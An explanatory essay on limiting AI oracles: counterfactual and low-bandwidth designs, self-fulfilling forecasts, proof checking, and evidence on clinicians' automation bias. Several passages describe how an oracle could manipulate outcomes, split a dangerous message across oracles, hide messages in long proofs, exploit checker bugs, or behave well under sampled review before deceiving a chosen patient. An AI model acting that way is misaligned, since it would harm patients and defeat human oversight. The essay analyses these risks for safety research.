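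Alignment would not remove all of the danger. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the fundamental problem is the power that superintelligence would confer, and how easily people could then create dangerous technologies, whether or not any system escapes human control. An isolated system that faithfully helps its users would also help an operator who seeks power. Isolation keeps the number of users small, but the developer still has to choose trustworthy ones.

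### Asking for less

Another reply is to accept the trade-off but question the second premise, that developers need very large effects from a single system. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed dividing the work among many limited AI services. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* describes each service as good at certain research problems, with human researchers still having to apply the results and build something new. Alice would then receive many smaller answers, each perhaps simple enough to test, and would have to combine them herself. She would understand much more of what she was building. The work would be slower, and a flaw could still come from the way the parts interact.

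Christiano also doubts that AI has to do anything decisive to be valuable. It could advance alignment research, or demonstrate the dangers of unaligned AI well enough that people take them seriously. He expects systems to become useful for this work before they become catastrophically dangerous, while Yudkowsky thinks that any system weak enough to be safe is too weak to prevent disaster. If Christiano is right, developers can, for a period, get valuable answers from isolated systems at a tolerable risk.

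The two disagree much less about what comes after that. Christiano, too, writes that if incredibly powerful unaligned systems were running on a server farm, humanity would have very little chance of keeping meaningful control over its future. Sotala and Yampolskiy similarly consider oracles safer than freely acting systems and a useful stepping stone towards safe ones, but not a solution, partly because an owner can fairly easily turn an oracle into an agent and many will want to. (Yudkowsky and Soares now think that developers won't isolate their systems in the first place.) On either view, a developer with an isolated system would do best to start with questions whose answers people can test and whose failures they can undo, and to leave requests like Alice's until it has much better reason to trust the system.

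## Whether answers can be limited or checked enough to be safe

Developers can make an oracle safer by restricting its answers, changing what it gains from them, or checking each answer independently of the oracle. These methods all work for some questions, but they work less well for requests like Alice's, where the answer is a new thing to build.

### An oracle that scores only when nobody reads its answer

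In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) make deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Their oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and tries to maximise a numerical reward. At least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it, and release brings the highest reward. The oracle would therefore give such an answer to any question, so they change the reward.

Their first design, the counterfactual oracle, works in five steps:

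1. People ask about something they can measure later, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The oracle answers, but nobody sees the answer yet.
3. With some small probability, the set-up hides the answer from people for good. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure.
4. After an erasure, an automatic system waits three months, compares the hidden answer with the real price, and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
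5. Without an erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.

In symbols:

reward = I × S(F, o)

I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the true value, and o is the oracle's answer. S is a proper scoring rule, a formula under which forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really expect. A common one is the negative squared error, −(F − o)².

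This oracle gains nothing by manipulating readers, because its reward is zero whenever anyone reads its answer. It can earn a reward only when its answer is hidden from people and scored automatically, and it then does best by being accurate. It produces each answer without information about whether the answer will be hidden, so people get the same accurate answer that the automatic system would have scored.

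The drawback is that the oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this by training a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. If the forecast stayed hidden, each company made a fixed profit. If it was public, investors and customers reacted, and the profit became 70 percent of the fixed amount plus 60 percent of the forecast. A company with a fixed profit of 6 made 7.8 after a public forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for public ones. For that company, a public forecast of 10.5 would have come true, but training did not reward the network for making it.

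Sometimes people want to know what will happen if nobody reads the oracle's answer. A health ministry, for example, might ask how many people will fall ill if it gets no warning. But the ministry then has to accept that some answers will be erased before anyone reads them. If each answer has a 1 percent chance of being erased, the ministry would ask about a hundred questions for each one that gets a score, and a forecast for ten years ahead would take ten years to score. The ministry also must not put an erased question to a second oracle, because the first might predict this and would then forecast a world in which people had read the second one's answer.

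The design suits forecasts of things that happen anyway. Some other answers are expensive to score. An answer about whether a medical treatment works is informative only if someone tests the treatment after an erasure. Inventions are even harder to score. To score a hidden genome for Alice's bacterium, someone would have to build the bacterium and put it in a field, so the hidden answer would affect the world after all.

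The guarantee also assumes that the oracle pursues exactly the reward its developers specified, and that it can't corrupt the automatic scoring. A misaligned system might have acquired some other aim in training, and a reward of zero wouldn't deter it. (Bengio's Scientist AI, too, depends on training producing the intended system.)

### A short list of permitted answers

The second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but restricts the oracle to a list of answers its developers believe to be safe. At the extreme, the list contains only "yes" and "no". For longer answers, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest message that could do harm and allowing only shorter ones. Nobody has a reliable way to make that estimate, so a cautious developer would choose a very short limit.

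Suppose the list names companies, and people want to know which company's shares will do best over the next week. A possible reward is:

reward = (n − r) / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of companies and r is the rank of the one the oracle chose. With five companies, the best choice earns 1, the second best 0.75 and the worst 0. The reward has to depend only on this answer, because an oracle that optimized for its total reward over many questions might give a series of answers that were individually harmless but dangerous together.

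This design can handle vaguer questions than the counterfactual oracle can. People could ask which of several research projects to fund, then fund both the oracle's choice and another project picked at random. They would reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out, which they could judge subjectively. The design works poorly when an answer can make itself true. If investors hear that the oracle has picked a company, they may buy its shares and push up the price. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions for which the best answer is the same whether or not anyone hears it.

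Even yes-or-no answers can convey a lot when there are many of them. Thirty such answers have 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, possible sequences. A chemist with a numbered catalogue of a billion compounds could ask 30 times whether the most promising one was in the first half of those remaining. No single answer would contain anything dangerous, but together they would let the oracle choose the compound. Specifying a new genome would take far more answers. Each DNA letter is one of four, so it takes two yes-or-no answers, and a bacterial genome of five million letters would take ten million. At one answer a second, that is nearly four months. A strict limit therefore comes close to ruling out designs like Alice's, but still leaves the oracle a lot of influence over choices among things that already exist.

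Using several oracles doesn't necessarily get around the limit. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine developers who trust messages of only five bits (a bit is one yes-or-no choice) but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits. The developers could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. This is safe if people can confirm the first half before they run the second oracle. Otherwise, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message, and both would benefit from the release that followed.

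Another precaution is to reset the oracle after every question so that it can't carry out a plan over several answers. The chapter *Strategies for an unfriendly oracle AI with reset button* examines Toby Ord's proposal for an oracle of this kind that answers only yes or no. It concludes that the oracle might still get a harmful message out in principle, but that it's unclear whether this could work in practice. Much depends on how well the oracle could hide that some of its answers were dishonest.

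Even a one-bit answer can cause harm if people have decided in advance to act on it. For example, if engineers ask whether a dam will hold overnight and the system wrongly answers "yes", they may not evacuate the village below. Restricting the system to a short list of answers protects people against intricate or persuasive messages, but not against a wrong answer.

### Questions people could answer for themselves

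In *Leakproofing the singularity*, a response to Chalmers's argument about the leakproof singularity, Yampolskiy (2011) proposed restricting the questions as well. He calls a question safe if people could have found the answer without the machine's help, and he would have a group of experts review each question first.

In his example, a scientist has two possible cures for cancer that seem equally likely to work. Each would take three years to develop and test, and the scientist asks an oracle which to try first. If exactly one works, choosing by coin toss would lead to a cure in four and a half years on average. An honest oracle would reduce that to three years, and a hostile one could extend it to six. Patients would die during the delay, but the scientist would still find the cure.

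The oracle has more influence if both cures work, because the scientist will probably stop after the first success. If one of them causes heart disease ten years later, a coin toss would pick it half the time, but a hostile oracle that knew this could pick it every time. For a single question, the oracle at most doubles the risk. Over 30 such choices, it could guarantee a combination that coin tosses would produce about once in a billion tries.

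People who ask only safe questions also give up most of what they wanted from a very capable system. The oracle can never suggest a third cure that nobody had thought of. It can save them time, and saving decades of work would be valuable, but experts can't be very sure that people would have found an answer unaided if it would have taken that long. A laboratory whose oracle has been right for years would be tempted to loosen the rule. Yampolskiy hoped only that a more secure form of confinement might delay the harm from superintelligence while people benefited from it.

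### Forecasts that make themselves true

A forecast can change the outcome it is checked against, even though being checkable makes forecasts look like some of the safest things to ask for. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative. In their example, a bank's model rates a borrower as risky, so the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default. A forecast can also make itself wrong. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, mentions traffic predictions that fail because drivers crowd onto the recommended route.

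Suppose a newspaper prints an isolated oracle's forecast of the chance that a bank will suffer a run, in which many depositors withdraw their money at once. In this example, which uses invented numbers, depositors stay calm if the forecast is below 30 percent, and the chance of a run is 5 percent. If the forecast is 30 percent or higher, they panic and the chance is 98 percent. Forecasts of 5 percent and 98 percent would therefore both be accurate.

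Now suppose the developers reward the oracle for a low squared error. If a forecast p matches the true chance, its expected squared error is:

p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p × (1 − p)

For the two accurate forecasts, that gives:

0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475

0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196

A nearly certain run is easier to predict than the survival of a bank that might still fail. A system rewarded only for accuracy therefore does best by forecasting a 98 percent chance of a run and so causing one. It doesn't have to lie or escape its isolation, and its record would look excellent. If it did this to 100 banks, about 98 would suffer runs, compared with about 5 after the other forecast.

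A counterfactual oracle has no incentive to cause a bank run with its forecast, because it predicts the chance of a run if nobody reads its answer. But if the bank is shaky and that chance is 40 percent, publishing the forecast still causes a panic. The only remedy is to restrict who sees it, for example by showing it to the bank's regulator but not to newspapers.

The same incentive can make forecasts inaccurate. Perdomo and colleagues describe a coin whose chance of heads depends partly on the forecast. Suppose that chance is 60 percent, plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50 percent. Only a forecast of 62.5 percent is accurate. Yet a forecast of 66.7 percent has a lower expected squared error, because it raises the true chance to 63.3 percent and makes the coin a little more predictable. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative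 predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that under every strictly proper scoring rule, an inaccurate forecast sometimes scores better than an accurate one. For yes-or-no forecasts, they show that some rules can make the inaccuracy as small as desired, but the rewards must vary enormously from one probability to another. With three or more possible outcomes, no rule can make the inaccuracy arbitrarily small. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found simple rules that discourage manipulation in yes-or-no forecasts.

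Whether a real model would behave this way depends on its training. Oesterheld and colleagues note that developers can repeatedly retrain a model on whatever followed its last forecast, without rewarding it for the forecast's effect. In the bank example, if the model started at 20 percent, few runs would follow and it would settle at 5 percent, whereas a model that started at 40 percent would settle at 98. This training removes the incentive to cause a run, but what happens to the bank still depends on where the model started. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists ways in which the incentive could return, such as a model that compares possible answers by their expected score, or competition that favours the models with the best records. Hudson's worst case is an AI that kills people to make the world more predictable.

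Developers can sometimes measure how much a forecast influences its outcome. If the invented company from the profit experiment starts with a public forecast of 6, retraining moves the forecast to 7.8 and then to 8.88. The second step is 60 percent of the first, which shows that 60 percent of the forecast feeds back into the profit. Hardt proves that two rounds of retraining are enough to measure the influence when it is constant, which it isn't when depositors panic at a threshold.

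Another remedy is to ask for a separate forecast for each action people might take. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic. A forecast of many cases leads a government to impose social distancing, which prevents them. A forecast of few cases leads it to do nothing, and many cases follow. Both forecasts are wrong, but the oracle can correctly predict many cases without distancing and few with it.

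Asking a forecaster what would happen under each possible action gives it a new way to mislead. In an example that Hudson takes from earlier work, one action has a 50 percent chance of success and another has a 25 percent chance. The forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If it is honest, people choose the better action and its expected score is −0.69. If it falsely puts the better action's chance at 20 percent, people choose the worse one, which is easier to predict, and its expected score rises to −0.56. People don't discover the lie because they never try the better action.

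Boeken and colleagues show that developers can fix this by tying the forecaster's score to how well the decision turns out for the people making it. But developers would then have to put a number on every outcome, which is difficult for something like a pandemic. Hudson avoids that by having two or more forecasters compete. Each is scored on its own accuracy minus the others' average accuracy, so a more predictable world helps none of them. In a small simulated environment, this training also removed manipulation that models had already learned. The main proof assumes that every forecaster has the true probabilities and aims only for a high score. If the forecasters also aimed to be released, they could have a reason to cooperate, as in Armstrong and O'Rourke's example of two oracles that each hold half of a message.

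### Proofs that a computer can check

People have to wait to find out whether a forecast was right, but a computer can check a formal proof straight away. The most impressive example so far is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude and released on 20 November 2026. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of an argument.

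The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof without relying on Alpöge's or Claude's reputation. Lean's shared library, Mathlib, already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code successfully. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code was exactly the one in Mathlib, and several checkers in different programming languages accepted the proof. The checkers worked on an inert copy so that malicious code in the original couldn't interfere with them, a precaution that would matter a great deal if the proof came from a hostile system.

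Checking the proof was also far easier than finding it. According to Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, a checker called nanoda accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes. Understanding the proof takes longer. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed the result by computer on 21 November, but a day later his 265-page draft explanation still depended on thirteen statements it did not prove. Much like Alice, mathematicians had an answer they couldn't yet follow, but they had good reason to trust it.

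The checkers can have flaws of their own. Lean's creator reports that AI agents are very good at finding bugs in its kernel, the small program that decides whether a proof is valid (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). A system that found such a bug and didn't report it could use it to get a false proof accepted. Breitner (2026, *Riemann con leche*) has not seen an AI agent try this without being asked, but he took the possibility seriously enough to create a new checker, con-leche. It comes with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem if standard set theory is consistent and the software running it works properly.

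Claude wrote con-leche and its proof under Breitner's supervision, so the same family of models produced both the Riemann proof and one of the programs that checked it. Relying on con-leche alone would therefore be worrying. Lean's official kernel and nanoda also accepted the Riemann proof, and the official kernel checked con-leche's own proof. To get a false theorem past all three checkers, a system would need to find a separate flaw in each or one that they all shared.

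A more common problem is that the computer may check the wrong statement. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret such code, warns that readers need to run some tests before relying on it. theHigherGeometer (2026), on the social network Mathstodon, quotes the post's count that in about 38 of 290 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code establishes only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main result, but a reader who saw only the words "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed it did.

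Somebody has to write the formal requirement for a new program, and it's easy to leave something out. This is less of a problem for a famous conjecture, because experts agreed on the right statement long before anyone had a proof. Suppose a hospital asks for software that lists patients in order of urgency, and the formal requirement is only that the list be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, so a checker will approve it.

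A proof also doesn't show that using the result is harmless, since a correct theorem might help someone break widely used encryption. The proof could also carry a message, because 17 million lines leave plenty of room for one. A cautious developer could choose the theorem, send the proof straight to the checkers, and let people see only whether it passed. This would reduce the answer to a single bit, but mathematicians would lose the explanation, which is most of what they want from a proof.

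### Medicine, engineering and policy

Some practical outputs can come with proofs too. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, suggest building oracles for mathematics alone, and note that engineers already use theorem provers on hardware and critical software. Such proofs can establish useful facts about an output, but each leaves something for people to find out in another way:

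| Output | What a computer could prove | What the proof leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Program that calculates drug doses | It never exceeds the limit that doctors set | Whether the limit suits the patient |
| Plan that matches kidney donors with patients | Every match is compatible on paper, and no other plan treats more patients | Whether the records are right, and whether the sickest should come first |
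| Microchip design | It multiplies any two numbers correctly | Whether the factory follows the design |
| Bridge design | It withstands every load on a list | Whether the list is complete |
| Tax and benefit rules | Nobody loses money by earning more | How people will change their behaviour |

Even for software, complete proofs are rare. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes a blogging website written entirely in Lean. Its author judged that only part of the site could be made correct by construction. Most of the work was ordinary engineering, with tests instead of proofs. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that researchers can reuse everything others have added to shared libraries, so formal checking should become easier as those libraries grow.

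Better libraries will help less with what the proofs don't cover. The designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State allowed for the steady pressure of the wind but not for wind twisting the deck. Their design would have passed a computer check against their own list of loads, but the bridge collapsed in 1940, four months after it opened, in a wind of about 65 kilometres an hour.

Drugs are less suited to proof than bridges because nobody has a complete model of the human body. A computer can confirm a molecule's structure, but only trials can show what it does to patients. Policies have the additional problem that people react to them, and sometimes to the forecasts that came with them.

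The Riemann hypothesis takes a few lines to state using Mathlib's definitions, while Alpöge's proof took 17 million lines. Experts could read the statement carefully and let machines check the proof. Nobody knows how to write a few lines that mean "this bacterium will do no harm", so Alice's employers would have to rely on field trials and on people to keep watching the fields afterward.

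## What happens when doctors and patients act on AI advice

No computer can prove that a prescription won't cause harm, so a doctor is usually the last check on medical advice. Researchers have tested this check many times, often by deliberately giving doctors wrong advice. The advice in these experiments was text or a score on a screen, which an isolated system could also supply.

Most of them study the danger of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice with too little checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. This bias is older than chatbots. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, describes a study of machines that interpret heart tracings but, unlike chatbots, could not give reasons for their readings. Clinicians accepted a wrong reading of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and in 10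 percent this led to unnecessary drugs.

### Whether doctors catch wrong advice

The largest drops in accuracy were in a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3 percent to 45.5 percent. A real product that was wrong 30 percent of the time would probably not stay in use for long, so these figures are better evidence of how far wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists than of how often they do.

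In a JAMA study, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 American clinicians why patients in written cases had acute respiratory failure. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73 percent of the time. Advice from a systematically biased model lowered this by about 11 points, while advice from a normal model raised it by about 3. Some clinicians also saw a picture showing which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the biased model. These parts were often irrelevant to the diagnosis, which should have revealed the bias, but accuracy was still about 9 points lower than without AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites the study as evidence that visual explanations don't eliminate the effect of biased advice.

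Physicians trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial that ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3 percent on diagnostic reasoning and the other group 84.9 percent, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the faulty advice was probably larger.

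The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. Because the other group received correct advice on all six cases, part of the 14-point gap is help that the first group missed. The harm compared with working alone could therefore be smaller than 14 points.

Doctors can give up a correct answer for an AI system's wrong one even after checking its sources. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied 46 physicians in dermatology. Each answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. None of the system's errors were planted. In 48 cases, the physician started with the right answer and the system disagreed. Physicians kept their right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none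 of the sources supported the system's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

These numbers are small, and the judgments were not randomly assigned, so a physician who already found the wrong answer convincing may have been more inclined to see support for it. Still, the physicians read the sources before deciding, as a careful gatekeeper would, and in these 23 cases that did not protect most of them from the wrong answer.

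Other studies report much lower figures. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, automation bias occurred in about 7 percent of cases. Time pressure didn't make the bias more frequent but seemed to make it more severe. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which accuracy fell after AI advice in 0.6 percent of observations.

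Much of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. In the dermatology study, 23 of 736 decisions went from right to wrong after the physician saw the system's answer, which is about 3 percent. But in the 48 cases where the system contradicted a physician who was right, the physician gave in 17 times, or 35 percent. The first figure is low mainly because the system was usually right. A simple formula separates the two:

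harmful decisions = decisions × share of advice that is wrong × share of wrong advice that doctors accept

The lung trial's 0.6 percent combines the last two shares. It is a good result for that system, but a hospital can't use it to predict how its pathologists would cope with a worse one.

### What doctors gain

The same 46 dermatologists were right 70.8 percent of the time alone and 82.6 percent of the time after seeing the system's answers. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, and only one dermatologist did worse overall. A hospital that banned the system to prevent those 23 errors would also lose the 110 corrections.

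AI systems can also diagnose very well on their own. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study of MAI-DxO in the journal Science. The system works through a case by asking questions and ordering tests. Several AI "doctors" propose and debate diagnoses, and the system weighs the cost of each test against what it might reveal. On 304 very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, it found the right diagnosis 83 percent of the time. Park (2026), writing for the Korean news site iNews24, reports that physicians scored 36 percent with textbooks and internet searches and 22 percent without them. On emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and physicians 47 percent.

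The physicians were generalists, as Park notes, whereas specialists or teams would normally handle cases this hard. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation did not establish what would happen to real patients, which Microsoft is working with a Boston hospital to study. Simulated patients also answer every question and can't get worse while waiting for a test.

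The best evidence from ordinary care comes from a study by Penda Health and OpenAI of nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi, Kenya (Korom et al., 2025). Some clinicians had an AI tool that read their notes during the visit and warned them only if it found a possible problem. This reversed the usual roles, since the clinician decided first and the AI checked the decision. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the records and found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Patients in the two groups reported similar recoveries, perhaps because most of them would have recovered anyway.

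Doctors can also lose some of the benefit of AI by ignoring good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 American physicians. Those with access to a language model scored 76 percent on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74 percent, not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. *Medical Economics* cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies that found no advantage for teams of physicians and AI over AI alone. *Medical Economics* also reports that people often override algorithms even after learning that the algorithm is more accurate, and that highly trained experts do this most.

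These results are compatible with the ones on automation bias, because the same doctor can easily reject a good answer from an AI in one case and accept a bad one in another. Doctors find it hard to tell good answers from bad ones. If they can't, a hospital that wants better average results has a reason to let them overrule the AI less often.

### Why better advice is harder to check

Suppose that a doctor and an AI system each answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has pneumonia. The doctor is right 80 percent of the time, and the two make mistakes independently. If the system is also right 80 percent of the time, then each is equally likely to be right when they disagree. If the system is right 99 percent of the time, the chance that it is right in a disagreement is:

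(0.99 × 0.20) / (0.99 × 0.20 + 0.01 × 0.80) ≈ 96 percent

A doctor who overruled this system whenever they disagreed would be wrong in about 24 of every 25 disagreements. A doctor who learns from experience to defer to it is therefore following a sensible policy.

Doctors who check AI advice also find fewer errors as the advice improves. A doctor who reviews 20 prescriptions a day would find about two errors a day if one prescription in ten is wrong, but only about one every ten working weeks if one in a thousand is wrong. In the second case, the doctor could easily have stopped looking before an error appears.

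The errors that remain are also likely to be harder to spot, because developers tend to fix the obvious ones first. They include answers that look well supported, like the ones that misled the dermatologists. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites research which found that people defer more to an output when it is harder to verify independently.

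A more accurate system can leave patients better off even if doctors become much worse at catching its errors. Suppose that a system gives wrong advice about 100 patients in every 1,000, and doctors accept 30 percent of that wrong advice, which leads to 30 harmful decisions. A better system gives wrong advice about only 10 patients in every 1,000, but doctors have grown used to trusting it and accept 80 percent of the wrong advice, which leads to 8. In this invented example, which counts every error as equally serious, harmful decisions fall by almost three-quarters. But the hospital now depends mostly on the system's accuracy. If the error rate suddenly rose to that of the old system and doctors kept their new habits, 80 patients in every 1,000 would get a harmful decision.

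### Loss of skill

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how well doctors perform colonoscopies without AI after their centres have introduced it. Four centres in Poland had recently started using a system that marks possible growths on the screen while the doctor moves a camera through the bowel. The researchers compared 1,443 examinations done without AI, some from the three months before the centres introduced it and the rest from the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 percent to 22.4 percent.

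If the drop was real, doctors had started missing growths in about one in 17 patients. But the study was observational, so differences between the two groups of patients, or a heavier workload, could explain some of the drop. The doctors were also experienced, and three months seems a short time to lose a skill that took years to build. They may instead have lost the habit of searching closely, which they could presumably regain faster than a lost skill. Medical Economics calls the erosion of skill a pattern "already documented" among endoscopists, which is too strong a conclusion to draw from this study alone.

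Doctors who train with AI from the start might have a more lasting problem, because they would have no earlier skill to recover. In the mammogram experiment, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, and they had gained that experience by reading mammograms themselves. A hospital could maintain some of this skill by having staff work a few sessions a month without AI, though patients in those sessions would miss any benefit the AI brings.

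### Patients acting alone

Patients who consult a chatbot at home have less knowledge than doctors for checking its advice, and often nobody else sees the advice before they act on it. In the British trial of GPT-4o's advice, most participants reported following it even when the problem was severe.

A language model that can identify a medical condition on its own doesn't always help patients identify it. Bean and colleagues (2025), at the University of Oxford, gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it, such as calling an ambulance or staying at home. Three language models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases when given the scenarios directly. People who discussed the scenarios with the same models named one in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases. They did no better than a control group who used whatever they normally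 would, such as a search engine.

The models had the knowledge, but participants often left out important symptoms and didn't always pick out the right condition when a chatbot mentioned it among others. A high score on a medical exam is therefore a poor predictor of how well a system helps its users. This also applies to an isolated system, because its only information about a case is what somebody types in.

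Sometimes AI advice omits the context that made it reasonable. Eichenberger and colleagues (2025) describe a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt (sodium chloride) with sodium bromide bought online. Three months later he came to a hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had bromide poisoning, which was common a century ago, when many medicines contained bromide. He spent three weeks in the hospital.

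His doctors never saw the conversation. When they asked ChatGPT themselves what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide, with no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning, but a pharmacist would probably have asked what the man planned to do with it. The case shows how a person can be poisoned by acting on a roughly correct statement without anyone intending harm, though we can't infer from one case how common such accidents are.

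### Taking the doctor out in stages

In most of these studies a doctor made the final decision, but Utah is now testing what happens when one doesn't. In October 2026 the company Nolla Health announced a state-authorized pilot in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for acne. Adults fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system can choose only from preapproved treatments applied to the skin, and it doesn't handle severe acne. Its limited choice of treatments makes it similar to a low-bandwidth oracle, which can give only answers from a short permitted list.

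ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes the company's account of the three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it.
2. For up to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews every case afterward.
3. From then on, a physician reviews a 10 percent sample each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the system has passed to a human.

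ASCO AI in Oncology describes one physician in the first stage and weekly samples in the third. To move to the next stage, Nolla needs written approval from the state, 95 percent agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also forbids Nolla to use its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical or medical harm from the system's outputs.

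This approach seems sensible for mild acne. The treatments are old, their side effects are well known, and a patient whose skin burns will notice and can message a physician. The third stage would protect less well against mistakes that patients don't notice. If the system prescribed a useless cream to one patient, there would be a 90 percent chance that no physician ever looked at the case.

The conditions for moving on are also less strict than they sound. If none of 500 patients has a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 170. That matters little for a face cream with decades of evidence behind it, but it would be a serious problem if regulators used the same test for heart drugs. Physicians in the first stage also judge a prescription that the system has already written. If they have automation bias, they will agree with it too often, and their agreement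 helps the company qualify to stop asking them. Nolla could avoid this by having them choose a treatment before they see the system's choice.

An earlier pilot in Utah has moved more slowly. Since January 2026, a system from the company Doctronic has handled requests to renew about 190 common medications. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a plan for physicians to review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterward. In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live, and it argued that every renewal requires a clinician to reconsider the dose, the side effects and whether the drug still works. The state kept the pilot going and later set up a joint working group with the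 board.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians were still checking every case after seven months. In the first five months, they agreed with 91 percent of the renewals the system recommended. When the first physician asked for more information, a second reviewed the case, and at least one of the two approved in 97 percent of cases. This measure is lenient because it counts a case as approved even if one physician had doubts. The physicians also thought 31 percent of the system's refusals were too cautious, and Doctronic's co-founder said the company could tune the system to approve more.

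That might well be right for patients who need their blood pressure pills, but it also trains the system to produce whatever its reviewers accept. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents and did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, according to its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

### Honest mistakes and deliberate ones

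Checking samples of a system's outputs and tracking how often doctors agree with it are useful ways to judge its reliability if its future mistakes resemble its past ones. That is a fair assumption when the mistakes are unintentional. A model that misreads one rash in a hundred this month will probably misread about as many next month, unless the patients or the software change, and a physician who checks a tenth of the cases will soon notice the errors.

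A misaligned system wouldn't have to be so regular. It could prescribe correctly for the first 500 patients and for years afterward, then give bad advice to one patient who mattered to its plans. The researchers in the mammogram experiment did a mild version of this by making the first ten suggestions correct. Radiologists then followed wrong suggestions that nobody had tailored to them. A capable system could choose the cases where its reader was least sure and supply sources that seemed to support its advice.

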